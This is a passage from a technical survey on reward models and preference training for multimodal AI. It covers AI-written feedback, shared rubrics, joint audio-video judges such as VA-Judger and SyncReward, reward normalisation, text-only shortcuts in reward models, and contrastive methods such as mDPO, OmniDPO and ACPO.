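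GPT-4o wrote the criteria for the training data. Given a pair of responses, it wrote a preference that would favour one of them, and three smaller models checked that the label followed from that preference. This process can teach a reward model to apply a criterion, but it provides no evidence that any user holds that preference, or of how common it is. Users also usually say what they want before they see the results, whereas GPT-4o wrote these criteria after seeing the responses and described differences that were already visible.

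The same question arises for learning from language feedback, because the two models that judged the revised answers had also helped to write the feedback in align-anything-200k. Language models also score Video-ChatGPT, AIR-Bench and InterleavedBench. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from imitating a style that such models score highly. ImageReward and HPS v2, two scorers trained on human choices between images, provide a partial check. Training with language feedback also scores higher on both than training with binary preferences, though on HPS v2 the advantage is only 0.06 points with DPO and 0.15 with PPO.

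Using a stronger model's feedback is a sensible way to improve a weaker one, but it is closer to distillation than to learning from people, and it cannot correct a preference that the stronger model gets wrong. A developer could have people write feedback for a random sample of prompts and check whether training on it leads to different answers than training on the stronger model's feedback.

### What words can convey about pictures and sound

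Written feedback works well for faults that people can easily describe. A comment such as "the ball is blue" identifies what the generator should change, and "the crackle starts when the dog jumps" identifies where the fault is. It is much harder to describe how a dog's legs should move at each moment, or what makes one voice sound natural and another slightly metallic. An annotator can often hear such a difference at once without being able to put it into words.

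In learning from language feedback, the critique only needs to lead the generator to a better second attempt, because the contrast between the two attempts captures the visual or audible detail that the critique leaves out. But this works only if the feedback model can detect the fault and the generator can use the critique. Ji and colleagues built each feedback model from the same model that produced the answers, so any fault that the model cannot detect is likely to be missing from the feedback. Revised images had the lowest win rate of any kind of revised answer, at 56.9%, which fits this concern.

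Some developers substitute text for scarce multimodal preference data. *MSRL* (2026) trains a reasoning reward model in stages, first on plentiful text preferences, then with captions and finally on a limited set of multimodal preferences. The early stages can teach general habits of comparison, such as checking each part of a request, but the model can learn to notice details that captions leave out only in the last stage, which has the least data.

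## One reward model for all modalities

Developers have tried three ways to combine shared and modality-specific criteria in one reward. Some add up the scores of separate reward models, some train one model to apply the same rubric to every modality, and others train a model to score a whole output at once, such as a video together with its sound. A shared rubric works fairly well for text answers about images, video and audio. When the output itself combines modalities, some part of the reward has to be based on all of them together, because separate scores cannot measure whether a sound fits a picture.

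### Separate scorers and shared models

Separate scorers are the easiest to assemble, because many already exist. *OmniNFT* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that generates video with sound, using five scorers: two for the picture, one for audio quality, one for the match between sound and prompt, and one for the timing of sound and picture. A developer can tell from the audio score when the soundtracks are poor, and can replace one scorer without retraining the rest. Separate scores also show when a clip does well on one measure and badly on another, which a total would hide. In a sample of 1,400 clips generated for the study, nearly half had a better picture than average for their prompt but worse sound, or the reverse.

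A shared model can apply what it learns in one modality to another that has fewer labels. *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding* (2026) describes UnifiedReward as the first reward model trained jointly on images and video to judge both generated media and text answers about media. A related model, UnifiedReward-Flex, chooses criteria to suit each prompt instead of using a fixed rubric. A shared model can still be more accurate on some tasks than others, as *Omni-Reward*'s results showed.

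### Omni-RRM and its shared rubric

In *Omni-RRM*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a shared rubric on three modalities. Their reward model takes a question about an image, a video or a recording, and two written answers. It gives each answer an overall score from 0 to 10, names the better one and compares them on the same five criteria for every modality: fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety. The evidence for these criteria should still vary by modality. For example, accuracy might depend on the objects in a photograph, the order of events in a video or the sounds in a recording.

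To build the training data, the researchers had a stronger and a weaker model answer each question. Two teacher models, GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-1.5-Pro, then compared the answers and explained their choices. The researchers discarded ties, malformed records and pairs on which the teachers disagreed. About 41,000 pairs remained, of which 17,000 concerned images, 12,200 video and 11,800 audio. The researchers needed the teachers because the stronger model's answer was not always better. In one set of audio pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose the weaker model's answer 32% of the time. Four people checked 300 of the final pairs, and their majority choice matched the label for 83% of them.

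Kong and colleagues say that the teachers based each criterion on evidence suited to the modality. However, their published annotation prompt does little more than insert the modality's name. It does not mention temporal consistency, for example, so this part of the rubric depends largely on what the teachers assess without being prompted.

The reward model first learned to imitate the teachers' records through supervised fine-tuning. The researchers then trained it with GRPO on a reward with three parts, each between −1 and 1:

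R = 0.5 × preference + 0.3 × rubric + 0.2 × format

The format part checks that the record has the required fields. The preference part compares the model's choice and its two scores with the teachers'. The rubric part mainly checks that each of the five criteria has some text under it. A fifth of the rubric part depends on whether comparative words such as "better" or "than" support the final choice.

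This reward does not check the explanation against the image or recording. If the teachers scored two answers 8 and 6, a record with the same scores and a complete explanation earns 1, even if the explanation contains invented details of the image. If the model instead swaps the scores and consistently defends the wrong answer, the preference part is −0.36, but the total is still 0.32.

### What the rubric adds

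For comparison, Kong and colleagues trained a version that gave no explanations. The table shows how often each 7-billion-parameter model chose the better answer (%).

| Test | Untrained | Trained without explanations | Trained with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench (images) | 57.8 | 64.0 | 67.1 |
| Multimodal RewardBench (images) | 57.5 | 60.6 | 72.9 |
| ShareGPT-Video | 66.3 | 68.7 | 80.2 |
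| Audio-HH-RLHF | 62.4 | 64.3 | 66.8 |
| Average | 61.0 | 64.4 | 71.8 |

The rubric raised average accuracy by 7.4 points, mostly through gains of about 12 points on two of the four tests. Covering audio does not seem to have hurt performance on the other modalities, since UnifiedReward-Think, a reasoning model for images and video only, scored 0.5 to 2.4 points lower on the first three tests.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the five fixed criteria, because a version that wrote free-form explanations might have improved just as much. In the examples that Kong and colleagues give, the scores and the choice come before the explanation. A model that writes in this order can't use the explanation to reach its choice, so the gain would have to come from training on explanations.

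### Whether the modalities help each other

Kong and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter version on parts of the data. The table gives its accuracy (%), with the untrained model for reference.

| Training data | Images | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 58.1 | 58.7 |
| Images, video and audio | 58.5 | 67.4 | 65.1 |
| Images and audio | 55.7 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Video and audio | 53.0 | 66.7 | 64.0 |
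| Audio only | 52.4 | 65.8 | 63.8 |

Image data clearly improved accuracy on images, which fell from 58.5% to 53.0% without it, slightly below the untrained model. The researchers also conclude that the modalities help each other, since training on all three gave the best result on every test. But most of these differences are small. Audio accuracy was 65.1% with all the data and 63.8% with audio alone, and the standard error on a test of 1,000 pairs would be about 1.5 points. Removing a modality also made the training set smaller, so some of the losses may come from having less data of any kind. A fairer test would replace the removed pairs with more pairs from the remaining modalities.

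The video results suggest that much of what the model learned is not specific to any modality. Training on audio alone raised video accuracy by 7.7 points, more than four fifths of the gain from training on the full data. In every test, the model compares two written answers, and it can learn to do that better from questions about any kind of input.

The audio test is weak evidence of how well a model judges sound, because a model could do well on it from a transcript alone. Kong and colleagues took text prompts from HH-RLHF, had a synthetic voice read them aloud and kept the original labels. They acknowledge that synthetic speech lacks the variation of real recordings, and say they found no suitable test with real audio.

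The reward model was used to select answers but not to train a policy. When it picked the best of five answers from another model, accuracy was higher than with a majority vote, by 0.6 points on images, 0.9 on video and 1.7 on questions about video with sound. It is trained to compare answers and does not produce calibrated scores for single ones. Since it judges only text answers, these results provide little evidence about rewards for generated images or sound.

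### Why separate scores cannot express a match

Suppose a reward for video with sound adds a score for the picture to a score for the sound:

total = f(picture) + g(sound)

A dog should go with a bark and a piano with piano music. For the dog, the reward must satisfy

f(dog) + g(bark) > f(dog) + g(piano music), so g(bark) > g(piano music)

and for the piano,

f(piano) + g(piano music) > f(piano) + g(bark), so g(piano music) > g(bark)

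Both cannot be true, so the sum gets at most one of these comparisons right, however accurate the two scorers are. Weighting the scores, multiplying them or taking the lower one leads to the same contradiction, as does any other formula in which a higher sound score never lowers the total.

Scorers that also receive the prompt can avoid the contradiction in this example. The sound scorer can give the bark a high score when the user asks for a barking dog and a low one when the user asks for a piano. But prompts rarely specify exact timing. Suppose the prompt is "a dog barks once", and the dog opens its mouth after one second in one video and after three seconds in another. Each video needs the soundtrack with the bark at the right moment, but the prompt is the same for both, so the contradiction returns.

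A third term that depends on both picture and sound removes the problem:

total = f(picture) + g(sound) + s(picture, sound)

If s is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the two sounds are equally good on their own, both comparisons give the correct result. Zhang and colleagues include such a term for synchronisation, so the proof doesn't rule out their reward. In principle, s could represent any preference over complete clips, but in practice it is difficult to learn accurately.

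### VA-Judger

*VA-Judger* argues that people's preferences over video with sound do not break down into independent judgements of picture and sound. The proof supports this claim for matching. It does not rule out adding up scores on several criteria, provided that some of the criteria concern picture and sound together, as the VA-Judger model does. The model takes two clips with their sound, scores each clip from 1 to 10 on each of five criteria, and adds up the scores. Two of the criteria, audio quality and video quality, each concern one modality. The other three are the match with the prompt, the consistency of picture and sound, and the completeness and coherence of the clip.

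The preference dataset VAPref-10K uses about 9,000 prompts derived from real videos. Annotators compared 9,146 pairs of clips, where both clips in a pair came from the same generator and prompt, and marked the criteria behind each choice. Another 1,150 pairs form the test set. Such pairs are hard to compare. In a pilot study, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 60% of them, versus 80% of pairs with a clear difference in quality.

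Training began with explanations that Gemini wrote for 4,390 easier pairs. For the hard pairs, the researchers kept 4,436 of Gemini's explanations that agreed with the annotators on both the choice and the criteria. The last stage was GRPO, with half the reward for the right choice and half for scoring the chosen clip higher on the criteria the annotator had marked. If the annotator marked two criteria and the model chose the right clip but got only one criterion right, the reward would be (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

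The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with people's choices (%). The first row averages seven automatic metrics after putting them on a common scale.

| Evaluator | Clear quality gap | Same generator | Unseen generators | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven metrics, averaged | 67.00 | 58.00 | 52.40 | 58.70 |
| Qwen3-Omni, untrained | 63.25 | 54.80 | 55.00 | 57.83 |
| VA-Judger | 76.25 | 66.00 | 63.40 | 68.43 |

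VA-Judger is about ten points better than the averaged metrics, but most of the gain probably comes from training on human preference data, not from judging picture and sound together. Qwen3-Omni, the model it was built from, also received both together and did no better than the metrics before that training. The metrics were given equal weights, so a fairer baseline would fit their weights to the same human choices.

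Individual metrics also contain information that the average misses. CLAP, which measures only how well the sound matches the prompt, was not among the seven. It agreed with people on 66.2% of the pairs from unseen generators, slightly more than VA-Judger, but was close to chance on the other two groups.

VA-Judger was also tested as a reward for training LTX-2, an open generator of video with sound. Twenty people chose among three versions of the model on 200 prompts. They picked the version trained with VA-Judger 62.3% of the time, the version trained with OmniNFT's separate metrics 27.6%, and the original 10.1%.

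However, synchronisation apparently got worse. DeSync, an automatic measure on which lower is better, rose from 0.430 for the original model to 0.592 for VA-Judger's version, while OmniNFT reduced it to 0.226. The researchers point out that OmniNFT trains directly on DeSync, which may explain its low value but not why VA-Judger's version did worse than the original. One possible reason is that the reward averages three criteria, only one of which is the consistency of picture and sound, so improvements in the other two can compensate for poor timing. DeSync is also an imperfect measure, as it agreed with people's choices on only 56% of the test pairs.

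### SyncReward

In *SyncReward*, Guan, Ba and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for timing alone. They used eight models to generate about 80,000 clips of speech, sounds tied to visible actions, musical instruments and ambient sounds. Annotators first decided whether the sound was related to the picture and, if it was, rated the synchronisation as 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (good). A clip of a dog with piano music would get no timing score, so the model learns more from the ratings about when a sound should occur than about which sound belongs.

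The model first learned from 2.2 million real clips. The researchers divided each clip into overlapping half-second segments and trained the encoders to match each segment of video with the sound from the same moment. The wrong options included other moments of the same clip, so the encoders could not rely only on general associations, such as dogs with barking. The researchers then froze the encoders and trained a small network to predict the human ratings from both streams together.

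On a separate test of 1,000 clips, the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.782 with the average human rating. Among pairs whose ratings differed by at least 0.75, it ordered 83.6% correctly. This result depended on human ratings of generated clips. When Guan and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on the same ratings, it improved by 12 to 18 points across the four kinds of sound. SyncReward, a much smaller model, was another 1 to 6 points better.

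The ratings were noisy. The three annotators of each test clip had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.23. Kappa gives the same weight to a disagreement between 1 and 2 as to one between 0 and 2, and only about 2% of comparisons between annotators differed by two points. Individual annotators' ratings correlated with one another at 0.45 to 0.50. If their errors are independent, even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only about 0.85 with the average of three ratings, so SyncReward is fairly close to the limit of this test.

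Guan and colleagues then used the score to train LTX-2.3, a newer version of LTX-2. In pairwise human comparisons, the trained model's preference score was 65.8%, compared with 32.3% for the original and 53.7% for the next-best synchronisation reward. They describe these figures as provisional. DeSync also improved, from 0.327 to 0.187. In one example, a singer's voice matched the picture better after training, but the instrument requested in the prompt had disappeared. The researchers recommend combining their reward with others that preserve the scene's content.

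### Choosing a design

A shared rubric is a reasonable default for a model that accepts every modality but answers only in text, because most criteria apply to every modality and AI teachers can supply many of the labels. The developer still needs training data for each modality, as the drop in image accuracy shows, and an audio test that cannot be solved from a transcript.

Separate scorers are suitable when each response contains only one generated modality, or when a developer has few human comparisons. When a response combines modalities, the reward needs at least one term that scores them jointly. A specialised term such as SyncReward is suitable if timing is the main fault, while a judge of the whole clip can also detect a sound that is well timed but wrong for the scene. The whole-clip judge takes more compute. For eight clips from one prompt, VA-Judger makes 28 comparisons and writes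 an explanation for each, whereas SyncReward computes eight scores.

The designs can also be combined. When VA-Judger is used to train LTX-2, its audio-quality score goes to the part of the generator that makes sound, its video-quality score goes to the part that makes pictures, and its three other scores go to both. A developer could add SyncReward to the scores that both parts receive, to help keep sound and pictures in sync.

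### Putting scores on a common scale

When one model handles separate tasks, their rewards don't always need a common scale. GRPO normalises the rewards for each prompt, so it makes no difference if a video scorer uses a range of 0 to 10 and an audio scorer 0 to 1. The scale does matter in RLHF with a drift penalty of fixed weight β, because doubling a reward has the same effect as halving β. The policy can then drift further in the modality with the larger scores.

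When several scores apply to the same response, they need a common scale. *HarmoniDPO* (2026), which trains a model to add sound to video, does not simply add its three rewards because their scales may differ. One solution is to convert every reward to a range of 0 to 1 and take the average, as *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) does for images. But a scorer whose values all fall between 0.70 and 0.75 will still have little influence next to one that uses the full range.

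*GDPO* (2026) instead normalises each reward within the group of responses before adding them:

advantage = sum over rewards of (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A final normalisation keeps the total from growing with the number of rewards. The table compares the formula without this step to ordinary GRPO, which adds the rewards before normalising them. Each clip earns 1 or 0 for picture and another 1 or 0 for sound.

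| Clip | Picture | Sound | Added first | Normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

Adding the rewards before normalising them gives the first three clips the same credit. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that, in general, this order discards information about trade-offs between rewards. Normalising first gives clip 1 more credit because a good picture is rarer in this group, but nobody chose that weighting. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that normalising first still weights rewards implicitly and leaves conflicts between them unresolved. Normalising first can also amplify the noise of a scorer that barely distinguishes the clips, as GRPO's own normalisation can.

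The experimental evidence favours some form of normalisation. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combined a Bradley-Terry reward for images with a checklist of 0s and 1s, and normalising each within its group allowed training to improve both faithfulness to the prompt and a separate preference score. *JavisDiT++* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested normalisation on video with sound. It used automatic scores to choose pairs for DPO, keeping a pair only if the winner was better in picture, in sound and in the match between them. With normalised scores, DeSync fell from 0.807 before training to 0.776. Without normalisation it rose to 0.821, and with a single average over all the scores it was 0.810. The differences are small, and the selection rule discards pairs in which one video has the better picture and the other the better sound. Those pairs may be the most informative about how people weigh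 picture against sound.

Equal scales and weights do not guarantee equal influence. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) describes a reward that gave equal weight to a model's descriptions of what it saw and what it heard. The judge awarded the visual score about three times as often, so the reward favoured visual descriptions. Normalisation also cannot determine how much people value a clean soundtrack relative to a sharp picture. A developer still has to learn that from people's choices.

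## Checking that training uses the image and the sound

A reward model can receive a picture and two written answers and still choose between the answers by their wording alone. Its accuracy with this text-only shortcut may be very high on new pairs from the same dataset, because the same wording patterns predict the labels there. DPO has a similar weakness, and rule-based rewards can fail to catch invented visual evidence when the final answer is correct. Developers can detect the problem by removing or swapping one modality and measuring what changes, and they can correct it by training on altered inputs.

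### Text-only shortcuts in reward models

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on each of three datasets and tested each model on all three. The datasets contain questions about images, with pairs of written answers. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V judged the answers. In POVID, the worse answer is a good one with invented details added, and in RLHF-V, people corrected a model's mistakes. The reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on new pairs from their own training dataset and 68.1% on the other datasets. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID but 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing.

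The researchers then removed the images from training, from testing or from both. The table gives accuracy on each model's own dataset (%).

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

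A reward model that never received a picture was only 1.2 points less accurate than one that did. In POVID, the invented details often have nothing to do with the question, so a model can learn to penalise irrelevant description without checking whether it is true. Length is another cue. The preferred answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of POVID pairs. Length is only part of the explanation, because text-only accuracy stayed high when answer lengths were balanced.

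More data of the same kind would probably not help much. When Li and colleagues cut the VLFeedback training set from 79,000 prompts to 3,000, accuracy on the other two datasets fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

To measure how much the scores depend on the shortcut, they split each unfamiliar test set into pairs that a text-only reward model judged correctly and pairs that it got wrong. The ordinary reward model, which received the images, was on average 39.5 points more accurate on the first group, with gaps from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six combinations of training and test data. Some of the gap probably has other causes, since the two models started from the same weights and some pairs are hard for any model.

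The shortcut also affects which answers a reward model selects. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B, and GPT-4o scored the chosen answers. The POVID model had perfect accuracy on its own test set, but the answers it picked scored 69.6 on LLaVA-Bench, lower than the 73.3 that InternVL2-8B scored without any selection.

### Reweighting with a text-only model

Li and colleagues use a text-only reward model to find the pairs in which wording is a poor guide, and give those pairs more weight:

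1. Make two copies of the starting model. One receives images and text, and the other only text.
2. For each preference pair, calculate the Bradley-Terry loss of both copies, L for the copy with images and L_text for the other.
3. Calculate weight = L_text / (L + L_text).
4. Multiply L by this weight when updating the copy with images, and train the text-only copy with its ordinary loss.
5. Discard the text-only copy after training.

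Suppose the copy with images gives the preferred answer a probability of 80% in each of two pairs, for a loss of 0.22. If the text-only copy gives the preferred answer 90% in the first pair, its loss is 0.11 and the pair's weight is 0.32. If it gives 20% in the second, its loss is 1.61 and the weight is 0.88, so the second pair counts about 2.7 times as much as the first.

This method raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, but lowered accuracy on familiar data from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data. The new reward models picked better answers than the ordinary ones in all nine comparisons, although on LLaVA-Bench the POVID model's choices scored 73.8, barely above the score without selection.

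The formula has two drawbacks. A pair that the text-only copy ranks correctly with high confidence gets almost no weight, even if the copy with images gets it badly wrong. If the text-only copy gives the preferred answer a probability of 99% and the other copy gives it 20%, the weight is 0.006. Mislabelled pairs may also get too much weight, because a wrong label can make the text-only copy fail, as a misleading text pattern does.

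### Preference losses that ignore the image

DPO compares two answers to the same question about the same image. If their wording is enough to tell them apart, the policy can reduce the loss without learning anything from the image. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this by training Bunny, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs with and without the images. The version trained without images did as well as the other, or slightly better, on MMHal-Bench, which tests for invented content in answers about images.

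Their method, mDPO, adds a comparison in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. Let A be the preferred answer to question x, m the original image and m⁻ an altered one. The implicit reward of A is

g(m) = β × log(π(A|m, x) / π₀(A|m, x))

and the two added terms are

image loss = −log sigmoid(g(m) − g(m⁻))

anchor loss = −log sigmoid(g(m) − δ)

The total loss is the sum of these terms and the ordinary DPO loss. Both sides of the image loss contain the same words, so wording alone cannot reduce it. The anchor loss addresses another problem, which is that DPO can make the preferred answer less likely as long as the rejected one becomes even less likely. With δ set to 0, the anchor loss pushes the policy to make the preferred answer more likely than it was before training.

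The derivation of DPO does not strictly justify the image loss, because the term c(x) cancels only when both sides of the comparison share a prompt, and here the prompts contain different images. The image loss is better seen as a heuristic that rewards sensitivity to the image.

The table shows GPT-4's scores on MMHal-Bench, from 0 to 6, with the share of answers containing hallucinations in brackets.

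| Model | Before training | DPO | mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 2.11 (58%) | 2.28 (56%) | 2.96 (42%) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.19 (57%) | 2.14 (65%) | 2.39 (54%) |

The image loss accounted for most of the improvement. Bunny scored 2.36 without it and 2.50 without the anchor. The largest gain was on questions that make a false claim about the picture, where the score rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO.

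Using a random crop of less than 20% of the original as the altered image worked better than using an unrelated picture, which a model can recognise as wrong without looking closely. However, Bunny's descriptions became less complete after training. On another test, the share of a picture's objects that it mentioned fell from 75.6% to 67.4%.

Later results are less favourable, and show that a contrast with a single altered image does not reliably improve on DPO. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on newer models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mDPO reduced the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 18.1% to 14.9%, but plain DPO reduced it to 11.5%. On HallusionBench, another test of visual errors, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 67.4% with mDPO and to 69.9% with DPO. The researchers' own method, which contrasts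 the original with three varied images instead of one, reached 11.5% on MMHal-Bench and 71.2% on HallusionBench. They ran mDPO with its original β of 0.1, a value at which their own method did poorly, so mDPO might do better with other settings.

### Extending the contrast to sound

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to video with sound in *OMNIDPO*. They built 9,141 preference pairs from 1,076 videos. An audio model described each soundtrack, and a vision-language model answered a question using the video and that description. This was the preferred answer, and the same model's answer without the description was the rejected one. Two annotators checked every sample.

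The loss adds two terms to DPO, both of the same form as mDPO's image loss. One compares the preferred answer's implicit reward given the original video to its implicit reward given a noisy version, and the other does the same for the audio. All three terms have equal weight.

The researchers tested the method on AVHBench, which asks yes-or-no questions about one modality when the other may be misleading, as when a video shows a dog that makes no sound. On questions about sound, the method raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 67.6% to 77.5%, while DPO on the answer pairs alone raised it to 68.7%. MiniCPM-o-2.6 improved less, from 72.8% to 76.7%, compared with 74.7% for DPO.

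The published figures also make it possible to calculate how often Qwen2.5-Omni made each kind of error (%).

| Questions about | False "yes", before | False "yes", after | False "no", before | False "no", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 64 | 40 | 1 | 5 |
| Picture | 40 | 10 | 11 | 21 |

The model reported far fewer sounds and objects that weren't there, but it also missed more that were. It evidently became less likely to answer "yes" overall. That can't explain the whole improvement, since false "yes" answers fell by much more than false "no" answers rose.

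Noise only weakly breaks the link between sound and picture because, as Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026) point out in *Don't Let the Video Speak*, a noisy soundtrack still broadly fits its video. They found that models rely too heavily on the picture in particular. When they gave a model more video frames, its accuracy on questions about sound fell from 76.8% to 74.0%. Adding sound to questions about the picture raised accuracy from 61.5% to 77.2%.

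Their method, audio-contrastive preference optimisation (ACPO), replaces the soundtrack of clip A with that of clip B. GPT-5 first splits each clip's caption into what a viewer could see and what a listener could hear. Two kinds of preference pair follow:

- The model receives video A with sound B and has to describe what it hears. The preferred answer describes sound B, and the rejected answer describes video A.
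- The answer is the full caption of clip A. The preferred input is clip A with its own sound, and the rejected input is the same video with sound B.

The first kind penalises a model for describing the picture when the question is about sound. The second penalises it for giving the caption the same probability after the sound has changed.

The researchers trained Video-LLaMA2 with each method, updating only the layer that connects the audio encoder to the language model. The table's first column shows the percentage of AVHBench's questions about sound that the model answered correctly. The second shows the percentage of times the model correctly answered "no" on the CMM benchmark when the picture was misleading. The third shows how closely its descriptions of swapped soundtracks matched reference captions.

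| Method | AVHBench | CMM | Swapped sound captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.0 | 64.5 | 13.1 |
| DPO | 76.0 | 72.0 | 16.5 |
| OmniDPO | 78.4 | 77.5 | 18.9 |
| ACPO | 79.9 | 82.0 | 30.6 |

The caption results are the most persuasive, because a model can't improve on them just by saying "no" more often. But 40% of the pairs in ACPO's training were of the kinds OmniDPO uses, so the table shows the benefit of adding swapped soundtracks to those pairs, not the benefit of swapping alone. It also doesn't establish that ACPO is better for every model. Baid and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on the AVHBench sound questions from 66.7% to 69.3%, a smaller gain than Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported for OmniDPO. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues updated all the model's parameters, so the two results are not directly comparable.

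### A procedure for checking each modality

A developer can check a reward model or a policy in four steps:

1. Remove one modality from the test items and measure the drop in accuracy.
2. Remove the same modality from the training data, retrain and test with complete inputs.
3. Swap the modality between examples, so that it conflicts with the others, and see which one the answers follow.
4. Repeat the tests on data from another source, where the wording patterns are likely to differ.

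The first two steps are the tests that Ye and colleagues used to separate needing an image from learning from one. To correct for guessing, they calculate

share retained = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

Without images, a model kept 83% of its raw accuracy on BLINK and 85% on MathVerse, two visual benchmarks. After the correction, it kept 27% on BLINK and 66% on MathVerse, so images matter much more on BLINK than they appear to from the raw figures.

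The same formula applies to the three datasets that Li, Wen and colleagues tested. Average accuracy was 91.4% with images and 90.1% when both training and testing lacked them, while chance is 50%. The share retained is therefore (90.1 − 50) / (91.4 − 50), or 97%. For the model trained with images but tested without them, it is 93%. Such figures give a developer reason to doubt that the labels teach the model much about images. The fall to 68.1% on other datasets shows that the wording patterns are also unreliable.

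Removing an input can also show how much a reward depends on it. *VCap* (2026) trains a model to write image captions, using a reward model that receives both the image and a reference caption. Retraining without the image in the reward lowered the average score on one captioning benchmark by 0.48 points, much less than the 3.87 points lost without the reference caption. When a prompt contains several images, a single one may supply most of the gain, so *ASTERISM* tests models with one image at a time as well as with none.

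Swapping is a stricter test than removal, because silence does not contradict a picture of a barking dog. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* describes a test that pairs the pictures and sounds of two clips in all four combinations. Suppose the question is whether a dog is barking, and one clip shows a barking dog while the other shows an empty beach with waves. The table gives invented values for log P(yes) − log P(no).

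| | Barking | Waves |
|---|---|---|
| Dog visible | 4 | 0 |
| Empty beach | 0 | −4 |

Changing the sound from barking to waves lowers the value by 4 in both rows, so the sound effect is 4. Changing the picture lowers it by 4 in both columns, so the picture effect is also 4. The "Shortcut Index" is the picture's share of the two effects:

index = |picture effect| / (|sound effect| + |picture effect|) = 4 / 8 = 0.5

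The index should be 0 for a question about sound. It was close to 0.5 in the two families of models tested, and neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning removed the problem. Training on all four combinations, with the correct answer always determined by the sound, reduced the index by 59.9%. It also made the model's answers follow the sound 13.7 percentage points more often when the picture disagreed.

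The captions in Baid and colleagues' experiment allow a similar check. Before training, Video-LLaMA2 scored 27.9 for describing sound with the original soundtracks and 13.1 with swapped ones, a drop of 53%. The drop was 43% after training with OmniDPO and 30% after ACPO, so both methods reduced the picture's interference but did not remove it.

Probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, may provide a warning sign without retraining. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) uses them to estimate which modality a model favours. On three benchmarks, hallucinations coincided with a higher estimated preference for the misleading modality. This is a correlation, so a developer would still need a swap to confirm that the modality caused the error.

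### When the text is enough

High text-only accuracy is not always a fault, because a reward model may not need the picture to reject an answer that contains an arithmetic mistake or dangerous advice. *BaseReward* (2025) reports that text-only preference data improved a reward model's judgement on multimodal tasks, especially in mathematics and safety. Reweighting against a text-only model reduces the influence of pairs that can be judged from text alone, which may be one reason accuracy on familiar data fell by 1.2 points.

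Losses that contrast inputs can do more harm, because they apply even when the altered modality is irrelevant. If a user asks what colour a ball is, noise in the soundtrack should not change the answer. But the audio term in OmniDPO still pushes the model to be less confident in the correct colour when the sound is noisy.

Training the model to rely on one modality can also weaken its use of another. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni with only the video term, it became worse at rejecting sounds that were not there. Its rate of correct "no" answers on CMM's audio questions fell from 78.0% to 63.0%. With all the terms, the rate rose to 83.5%. When Baid and colleagues trained only on pairs that contrast soundtracks, accuracy on questions about the picture fell below that of the untrained model.

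These side effects can be avoided. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that OmniDPO improved average results on two general reasoning tests by 2.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 3.6% for MiniCPM-o-2.6. By contrast, a method that counteracts the influence of text while the model answers made reasoning worse, probably because it also removed useful knowledge.

The safest remedy may be to choose training questions that cannot be answered without the image or the sound. The coordinate-plot questions from Ye and colleagues require the image, and ordinary GRPO on them raised accuracy at finding the right point from 42.5% to 87.5%. When the same images had a caption containing the answer, the gain shrank by nearly two thirds. For existing preference data, a developer could ask annotators whether their choice would change without the image or the sound, and apply the contrast only to the pairs where it would.

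## Reinforcement learning when the model answers in text

GRPO works unchanged on a model that answers in text, even when the prompt contains a photograph, an audio recording or a video. But developers have to change the training questions, the order of the training stages and the computing system, and keep perception from getting worse as reasoning improves. In one comparison, training on text alone improved reasoning about video with sound slightly more than training on the videos did, with less than half the computing resources. Nearly all of these experiments reward correct answers, so the gains they show are in reasoning rather than in following people's intentions.

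### Choosing the questions

*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained an open model that takes in every modality and answers in text. The main multimodal stage of training uses about 120,000 prompts and five automatic checks. Multiple choice accounts for 34% of the prompts, matching a reference text for 31%, mathematics for 26%, clicking the right place on a screen for 6% and transcribing speech for 3%. The reward for a transcript is 1 minus the word error rate, so a transcript with one wrong word in ten earns 0.9. About 4,000 prompts lack the evidence needed for an answer, so that the model learns to abstain.

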